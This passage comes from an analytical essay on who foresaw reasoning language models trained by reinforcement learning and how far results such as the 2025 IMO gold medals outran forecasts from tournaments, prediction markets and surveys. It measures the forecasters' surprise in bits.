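Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, had already measured how far thinking can replace training in a game. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Saved versions of the networks then played one another, using tree searches of different sizes to choose their moves. On a 9-by-9 board, a network with a tenth of the training played equally well if it used about 15 times as much computation per move. Two players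 are therefore about equally strong if they have the same value of

$$\log_{10} C_{\text{train}} + \frac{\log_{10} C_{\text{test}}}{1.18}$$

where $C_{\text{train}}$ is the computation spent on training, $C_{\text{test}}$ is the computation spent on choosing moves, and 1.18 is the base-10 logarithm of 15. The searches ranged from 1 to 512 positions, so at this rate the largest could make up for about a 200-fold difference in training. There was also a limit to what search could do, because each network's strength eventually levelled off as its search grew.

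Jones had thought that play needed much less computation than training, and was surprised that computation in one could so easily replace computation in the other. Jones's explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

Jones made no forecast about language models. In OpenAI's curves for o1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a mathematics exam about as much as a threefold increase in thinking. Extra thinking could therefore replace more training for o1, at least on that exam, than for a Hex program.

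The analogy with games was also weak because a game such as Hex ends in a win or a loss, so researchers don't have to decide whether to grade the moves in between. AlphaZero learned from outcomes alone, but it also used tree search, and people who applied its methods to language models mostly adopted the search.

### General methods and built-in knowledge

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off. In 1997 a program using massive search defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used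 knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

Sutton's argument was a good reason to doubt that human step labels would be the long-term answer. Such labels build people's idea of good reasoning into the training, and Lightman and colleagues' gains from 800,000 of them could have been the early benefit that Sutton warned about. He wanted AI that "can discover like we can" rather than AI that merely contains what people have discovered. R1-Zero partly fits that description because it found its way of reasoning by trial and error, but only after pretraining on an enormous amount of human writing.

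However, Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. A reader in 2023 could have used the essay to argue equally well for Monte Carlo tree search over reasoning steps or for reinforcement learning without it. DeepSeek tried both, and only reinforcement learning without tree search worked. Sutton's argument was therefore more useful for ruling out hand-built methods than for choosing between these two.

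Hyung Won Chung, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, argued more specifically in a talk called "Don't teach. Incentivize." that developers should give a model a goal that rewards general skills and let it work out those skills itself, rather than try to teach it each skill directly. A reward for correct answers to hard problems gives a model such a goal.

Of all these arguments, Chung's comes closest to explaining why the actual method works. He said the talk dated from 2023, but he posted it only after OpenAI had announced o1, so it was not a public forecast. It may still show what some people inside OpenAI were thinking.

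### Watching language models write

Other forecasters based their predictions on what language models could already do. On 27 March 2023, Gwern (2023) replied on Twitter to LeCun's argument about compounding errors, offering "inner-monologue", Gwern's name for chain of thought, as a counterexample. The reply had 387 views on Twitter.

Gwern had been following the idea for some time. The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* on Gwern's website lists an entry by Gwern from 2021, next to that year's first papers on having models write out intermediate steps. But Gwern replied to LeCun in a single line and didn't suggest how to train models to recover from their errors.

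The most detailed early forecast is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, published on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo wrote a history of the next five years, one year at a time, making each year as plausible as he could given the one before. Much of it concerns "bureaucracies", programs that combine many calls to language models. For instance, a program that compares prices and buys a USB stick might be one department of a larger assistant.

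*What 2026 looks like* predicted that in 2024 some programs would have the model write a "stream of consciousness", leaving notes for itself as it went. This would work less well than people hoped, even after fine-tuning, because the model would get distracted and end up writing gibberish. By 2025, bigger models would be out of fashion. Developers would instead run their models for longer before answering, and use reinforcement learning to train a whole bureaucracy at once.

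Kokotajlo was therefore right about reinforcement learning and thinking time, and very close on the date, since DeepSeek published its recipe in January 2025. The essay's entry for 2024 also fairly describes most models before o1. But the solution was simpler than Kokotajlo imagined. In the essay, experts design increasingly clever arrangements of many trained parts, whereas R1 is one model that writes a single stream of consciousness, which worked once the training was right.

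Kokotajlo was also wrong about the training tasks. In the essay, the breakthrough comes from Diplomacy, and developers then train larger models on more games. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he called this part "totally wrong" because companies had used mathematics, programming and web research problems instead. He also said that the essay's notes to self were basically chain of thought, that its bureaucracies corresponded to later systems of several cooperating agents, and that he got the exact years right partly by luck.

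In praising the essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right", before listing exceptions such as the date when AI would first beat people at Diplomacy. For reasoning, he did get the direction right, but this praise gives him too much credit for the method. People inside the companies may also have found the direction less surprising. Kokotajlo has since recalled that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the essay seemed about right when it came out.

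In July 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI surveyed techniques, including tree search and repeated sampling, that let a developer train a model less and use more compute on each answer. They thought this would go furthest where a program can easily check the result, for instance by running tests on code. One reader objected that 100 lesser mathematicians cannot do the work of one great one, however much time they have. That is a good objection to repeated sampling, and GPT-4o's small gain on the AIME from voting over 64 answers later supported it. The objection is weaker when a model instead spends longer working on a single answer.

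### Three months before o1

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, came closest to predicting the final result. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that models had a large "test-time compute overhang". He meant that they already had most of the ability needed for long problems but could not yet use it, because they could write only a few hundred tokens of coherent reasoning.

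To show what models were missing, Aschenbrenner converted tokens into human working time, assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, hundreds of tokens equal a few minutes of thought, tens of thousands equal about half a working day, and millions equal several months. The 8,793 thinking tokens that R1 later averaged on competition mathematics problems equal about an hour and a half.

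Aschenbrenner suggested that "a small amount of RL" might be enough to teach a model to plan, search over possible solutions and correct its errors. His example of error correction was "hm, that doesn't look right, let me double check that", which is very similar to what R1-Zero later wrote. He said models lacked this skill because people rarely write down their inner monologue, the same reason Parascandolo of OpenAI gave later, and concluded that they needed a new kind of training.

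Aschenbrenner used Jones's Hex results to estimate the possible gain, and presented the figure as a rough illustration. If the same trade-off held for language models, using 10,000 times as many tokens might match the gain from about 1,000 times as much pretraining. Jones's results imply about 2,500 times, so Aschenbrenner's figure was a cautious rounding. But Jones had varied the search only 512-fold, in a game, and had seen the benefit level off.

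He was less clear about the method. He imagined a stream of millions of words in which the model tries different approaches and revises its work, which sounds like a single chain of thought. But he also wrote about teaching the model an "outer loop", and elsewhere in the chapter he praised systems in which several models plan, propose and criticise solutions.

He also did not say what the reward should be. He came closest in a passage about the shortage of training text, where he compares a model to a student who tries practice problems, fails, gets feedback and tries again until one comes out right. This resembles training on correct answers, but the student's feedback could come from the answers at the back of the book or from a teacher who marks every line, and researchers disagreed about which kind of feedback to use.

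Aschenbrenner deserves somewhat less credit for this forecast than Kokotajlo does for his. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI while o1 was under development, the Q* reports had been public for seven months, and he noted himself that people were working on models that think before they speak. He may have reasoned mostly from public trends, but outsiders cannot tell how much he already knew. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later scorecard, includes his passage on thinking time and describes his general method of adding up factors of ten as unusually well calibrated. That judgement is about the amount of progress and has little to do with how developers would achieve it.

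### An expectation withdrawn too soon

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), came to expect something similar because he was worried about safety. He had worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* describes a mid-2017 prototype with language models that did not look promising enough to scale up.

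In 2018 and 2019, Christiano expected powerful AI to resemble AlphaZero, or DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, with reinforcement learning taking up the large majority of the training computation. He feared this would make models much more capable and harder to align. By 2023, companies were using very little reinforcement learning on their language models. Christiano wrote in an online discussion that he had been wrong about this, although he still thought reinforcement learning might become more important.

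OpenAI announced o1 about a year later, and by July 2025 xAI seemed to be using as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Christiano's original expectation was therefore partly right, though an equal split is not a large majority.

Christiano was recalling an old forecast, but his account is fairly trustworthy. He gave it before o1 existed, while admitting he had been wrong, so he had no reason to make the forecast sound better than it was.

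In the same discussion, Christiano looked back at an essay from 2015 about agents built from language models. He thought his biggest mistake had been to overestimate the need to divide a task into pieces, when a model could work through everything in a single chain of thought. His 2018 view of reinforcement learning and his 2023 view of chains of thought together describe much of what DeepSeek did with R1, but he had given up the 2018 view by 2023.

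### Right about the gains, but expecting search

Some people correctly predicted that thinking time would bring large gains and expected those gains to come from tree search. In an online discussion after OpenAI announced o3, one participant said the result had been predictable from the Q* reports of November 2023. The participant had expected OpenAI to succeed with something like "an LLM with A*/MCTS stapled on top" (MCTS is Monte Carlo tree search) and to "demolish well-posed math problems".

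The forecast was right about the company, the kind of problem and the size of the effect, but wrong about the method, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell. When another participant asked for a public record, the forecaster could offer only a private message from 1 December 2023, which gave no probabilities. The forecast also depended on a leak about OpenAI's work, so it is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the result from general principles.

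Aidan McLaughlin argued publicly for search before o1 came out. *AI Search* (2024) starts from computer chess. Leela Chess Zero, a program that taught itself by playing, beat the hand-written program Stockfish in 2019. Leela's developers then trained larger and larger networks, much as language model developers were doing. In 2020, just after they finished their largest network yet, Leela lost to Stockfish because, according to McLaughlin, "Stockfish had better search."

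McLaughlin concluded that giving language models search could change the course of AI, and later said that o1 had proved this right. The essay defines search as the ability to think for longer, which o1 can do. But under this definition, McLaughlin would have been right whether OpenAI had used tree search, majority voting or a long chain of thought. The chess example suggests tree search, since Stockfish's search is a separate procedure that examines possible moves one after another. The surviving copy of the essay contains a screenshot from November 2024, two months after o1's announcement, so the wording may have changed since publication.

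### Why others expected something else

People who did not expect reinforcement learning to produce reasoning had good reasons at the time, including the method's recent history. Brown recalled in the interview with Sequoia Capital that reinforcement learning with neural networks had been the most exciting part of AI from about 2015 to 2019. Then GPT-3 achieved a great deal without it, and many researchers lost faith in the method or moved to other work.

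Brown thought researchers had also drawn the wrong lesson from AlphaGo, which learned from a large collection of human games before it learned by reinforcement. Many researchers regarded this first stage as a flaw, especially after AlphaZero did better without it. For language models, learning from people first turned out to be indispensable. Aschenbrenner compared language models to the original AlphaGo in June 2024, describing imitation of people as the first step and asking what the second step would be for language models.

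The published experiments were not very encouraging either. Together with LeCun's argument, they made it reasonable to expect that a longer chain of thought would mostly give a model more chances to make mistakes. Kokotajlo assumed much the same in his entry for 2024.

Some readers agreed with Aschenbrenner about the direction of progress but doubted its speed. One forum user thought he was underestimating the gap between a chatbot and an agent that can do a job, which seemed "stubbornly large". Models could already read much longer texts than before, but this had helped the user less than expected.

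### Direction and method

"Not stated" in this table means that the surviving statement does not address the point.

| Forecast | Reinforcement learning | Reward for the answer alone | Single chain, no outside search | Gains from thinking time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018–2019 | Yes, most of the computation | Not stated | No, divided tasks into pieces | Not stated | None |
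| Sutton, 2019 | Learning in general | Not stated | Not stated | Search in general | None |
| Jones, 2021 | In Hex | In Hex | No, tree search | In Hex | None |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Yes, mainly on games | Not stated | No, many trained parts | Yes | 2025 |
| Brown to Imbue, February 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | None |
| Gwern, March 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Implied | None |
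| Villalobos and Atkinson, July 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | None |
| Forum participant, December 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | No, tree search | Yes | Not recorded |
| McLaughlin in *AI Search*, 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but the example is search | Yes | None |
| Aschenbrenner in Situational Awareness, June 2024 | Yes, a small amount | Not stated | Probably | Yes | By 2027 |

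Most of these forecasters expected gains from thinking time. This was the easiest part to foresee, because game-playing programs already improved with more thinking time and people also do better on hard problems when they have longer. It was also the least useful part for deciding what to build. In late 2024, Rush and Ritter listed four ways OpenAI might have trained o1, and all four would produce a model that thinks for longer. A developer who fully believed Brown in February 2023 would still not have known whether to buy step labels, write a tree search or train on final answers.

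Lambert's first guess after o1's release confirms that knowing the direction of progress did little to help people identify the method. He guessed that o1 used step rewards and search, even though he had seen its scores and the chains of thought OpenAI published, which was much more evidence than any earlier forecaster had.

No one in the table proposed rewarding a language model only for its final answers. Luong and colleagues, among others, had already tried a reward close to this, but they did not foresee how much it would achieve. The forecasters who expected great progress did not specify what reward would produce it.

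People who reasoned from different evidence predicted different parts of the result. Game-playing systems gave the clearest evidence that thinking time helps, but they also used tree search, which language models turned out not to need. Gwern and Aschenbrenner, who paid attention to how language models write, came closest to predicting a single long chain of thought, probably because they could already see models doing a little of it. Christiano made the best early estimate of how much computation reinforcement learning would take. The argument for general methods favoured a simple reward over human judgements of each step, but only Chung is known to have developed that argument into something like a training recipe, which became public after it had worked.

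This record is also biased in two ways. The people with the strongest evidence before September 2024 worked at OpenAI and had commercial reasons to keep quiet, so the public forecasts understate what the best-informed people expected. Readers also remember these essays and posts because their predictions came true. Nobody has counted the equally confident forecasts from those years that predicted something else, so a few correct guesses can't show how reliable the reasoning behind them was.

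## How far the results outran numerical forecasts

Tournaments, surveys and prediction markets record bad forecasts as well as good ones, so they give a fairer measure of how surprising a result was. The best-documented case is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. In 2022, a group of people with excellent forecasting records gave AI about a 2% chance of achieving this by 2025. Two companies' models achieved it in July 2025.

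### Surprise in bits

The lower the probability someone gave an event, the more its happening should surprise them. Information theory measures this as

$$S = \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

where $p$ is the probability the person gave to what actually happened. The unit is the bit. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads, and each further bit is like one more head in a row.

| Probability given to an event | Surprise if it happens | Surprise if it doesn't |
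|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.6 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The steps from 50% to 10% and from 10% to 2% each divide the probability by five and so add 2.3 bits, although the first looks much bigger.

One surprise doesn't prove a forecast wrong, since about one in fifty events given a 2% chance should happen, but it is evidence in favour of anyone who gave the event a higher probability. If one person said 10% and another said 2%, the evidence favours the first by five to one.

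### What forecasters expected in 2022

The 2% figure comes from a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and related developments. Some were superforecasters, who had done very well in earlier forecasting contests, and others were subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred. The bits below are calculated from those probabilities.

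| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |

The four results aren't independent, because someone who underestimates AI progress in general will be wrong on all four. It would therefore be a mistake to add up the superforecasters' column, which comes to 15 bits, or odds of about one in 32,000.

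The table also reflects progress from methods other than training models to reason. GPT-4o scored 88% on MMLU without that training, so the forecasters had underestimated the older methods too. Both groups expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than the world got, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the experts were about as accurate as the other group.

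Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had made their own forecasts for the olympiad a few months earlier. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in February 2022, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI system would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those contests. The rule for identifying the hardest problem usually selected the sixth.

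Christiano calculated beforehand how much credit each outcome would earn. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, because his 16% forecast was twice Christiano's 8%. If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because the 92% chance he gave that outcome was barely more than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano first suggested that if an AI won gold, observers should give Yudkowsky's views twice as much weight as his own, but he withdrew this as a general rule because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

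*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) quotes a series of median forecasts for when an AI would win a gold medal. The median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 in July 2022, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024, when it was only a year too late. By far the largest revision, from 2043 to 2029, came more than two years before OpenAI announced o1.

### The medals of July 2025

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Both used language models that wrote proofs in ordinary English within the students' time limit of two 4.5-hour sessions. The year before, DeepMind had earned a silver-medal score with specialised systems that worked in formal languages. Experts had to translate the problems into those languages, and the computation took two to three days.

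Neither company published its training method. The table draws on DeepMind's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025); OpenAI's statement, which appears in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*; and Scientific American's interview with OpenAI's team, *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025).

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
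|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, with general-purpose methods | Yes, with new methods and theorem-proving data |
| Reward | Not published, but went beyond clear-cut, checkable answers | Not published |
| Single chain of thought | Not stated | No, explored several solutions in parallel and combined them |
| More thinking time | Yes, hours instead of minutes | Yes |
| Extra help | No tools or internet | A collection of good solutions, and hints on olympiad problems |
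| Who graded the proofs | Three former IMO medallists | IMO coordinators |

The medals therefore support the recipe's use of reinforcement learning and thinking time, but they don't show that rewarding a checkable final answer is enough. The olympiad requires proofs, which can't be graded by checking a final answer, and Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, presented the result as going beyond that kind of reward. DeepSeek's proof verifier is a published example of how to do this. DeepMind also didn't rely on a single chain of thought.

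### How much of it was luck with the problems

The 2025 contest favored the models because five of its six problems were relatively easy. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rated those five at 25 or below on a difficulty scale where the hardest problems get 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated that low. Chen rated the sixth problem 50, and neither company's model solved it. In May, DeepMind's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad, so Epoch AI concluded that the medals mainly showed greater reliability.

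Christiano had anticipated this. In the discussion under his 2022 post, he said that with several contests to try, one would probably have an easy set of problems, and that this accounted for most of the probability he gave to gold. He therefore gave a lower probability to the hardest problem being solved, and he was right about that. Easy problems don't explain away the result, because only about 8% of contestants get gold, so the score required rises when the problems are easier. In 2025, gold required five complete solutions.

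### How forecasts moved after o1 and o3

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, bet on the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky from the start. The early prices mean little, since one trader reported pushing the price from 58% to 40%. The market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* shows a purchase at about 81% by the time people were discussing o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3. One trader called a jump to 85% "a pretty crazy vibeshift compared to a year ago".

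The price then fell to about 40% shortly before the contest, according to a comment on OpenAI's announcement. It may have fallen because Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest would count, which disappointed traders who wanted to test new models on the 2024 problems. It may also have fallen because every model at first did badly in March on the American olympiad, which also requires proofs. A trader at 40% had 1.3 bits of surprise when the medals came, compared with the superforecasters' 5.4. The price rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market paid out in December, after Christiano confirmed the result.

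Forecasts of when general AI would arrive, meaning systems that can do roughly everything people can, moved much less. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reports that when OpenAI announced o3, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, moved one year earlier, to mid-2031. That forecast had varied between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023, so this move was within its normal range. Manifold's forecast moved from 2030 to 2029.

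The post suggests that forecasters may already have allowed for gains from longer thinking. That is possible, but people who thought the result unimportant would have moved just as little. Suppose two forecasters each give general AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030. The first had thought a result like o3's was 90% likely. Its arrival can raise the 30% to 33% at most, because

$$P(\text{AI by 2030} \mid \text{result}) \le \frac{P(\text{AI by 2030})}{P(\text{result})} = \frac{0.30}{0.90} \approx 0.33$$

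The second forecaster had given the result a 5% probability, but thinks a model is equally likely to become good at competition problems whether general AI is near or far. This forecaster therefore gets 4.3 bits of surprise, but their probability that general AI is near stays at exactly 30%. To an outside observer, the two forecasters look almost the same.

Forecast dates can also move only slightly because good and bad news offset each other. In late 2024, many people argued that progress from larger models had stalled, which would have pushed the dates later just as o3 moved them earlier.

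Christiano avoided some of this ambiguity by saying in 2022 that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Few forecasters write down such conditional estimates, so usually nobody can tell why a long-range forecast did not change.

### A survey interrupted by o3

Better evidence on whether people expected o3 comes from a survey that happened to be open when OpenAI announced it. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe how 421 people predicted the best AI scores for the end of 2025, answering between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their predictions with the results:

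| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

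The almost perfect FrontierMath forecast combines two groups whose medians were wrong in opposite directions. The median was roughly 10% among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, about 30 points too low, and roughly 50% among those who answered afterwards, about 10 points too high. When OpenAI announced o3, it reported a score of about 24%, already higher than the first group's median forecast for a year later.

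Everyone in that first group could have known about o1. They also expected faster progress than most people, since half of all respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If even they did not foresee o3's mathematics score, forecasters in general are unlikely to have fully allowed for it. Long-range forecasts more likely moved little because people doubted that such scores mattered much, or because other news offset them.

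Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges did, depending on the benchmark, so as a group respondents were about as uncertain as they should have been. This record is much better than the tournament's on AI, but the comparison is unfair because survey respondents forecast one year ahead rather than about three, and most of them had some experience in AI.

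### The right score by another route

A forecaster can predict a score correctly without anticipating the method that achieves it. One prediction quoted under OpenAI's announcement put the chance of gold for AlphaProof, DeepMind's formal theorem prover, at 70%. Nearly all of that probability came from the possibility that the contest would have at most one hard problem in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. The contest had exactly one, and DeepMind won gold, but with a language model. The formal approach would have worked too, since the company Harmonic solved the same five problems with a system that writes formal proofs.

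Christiano and Yudkowsky's numbers didn't depend on the method either, since a gold medal from a formal prover would have earned Yudkowsky the same one bit of credit. Christiano wrote that the two were optimistic about similar ways of proving theorems, so they disagreed about timing.

Even some people building these systems expected slower progress. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei recalls being asked in his first week at OpenAI when a model would win gold at the IMO, and thinking 2025 was "really unlikely". In 2021, as a doctoral student, he forecast that the best score on MATH in July 2025 would be 30%, and he thought other forecasters were too optimistic. GPT-4o doubled that score without being trained to reason at length, and o1 reached 94.8% ten months before the forecast's target date.
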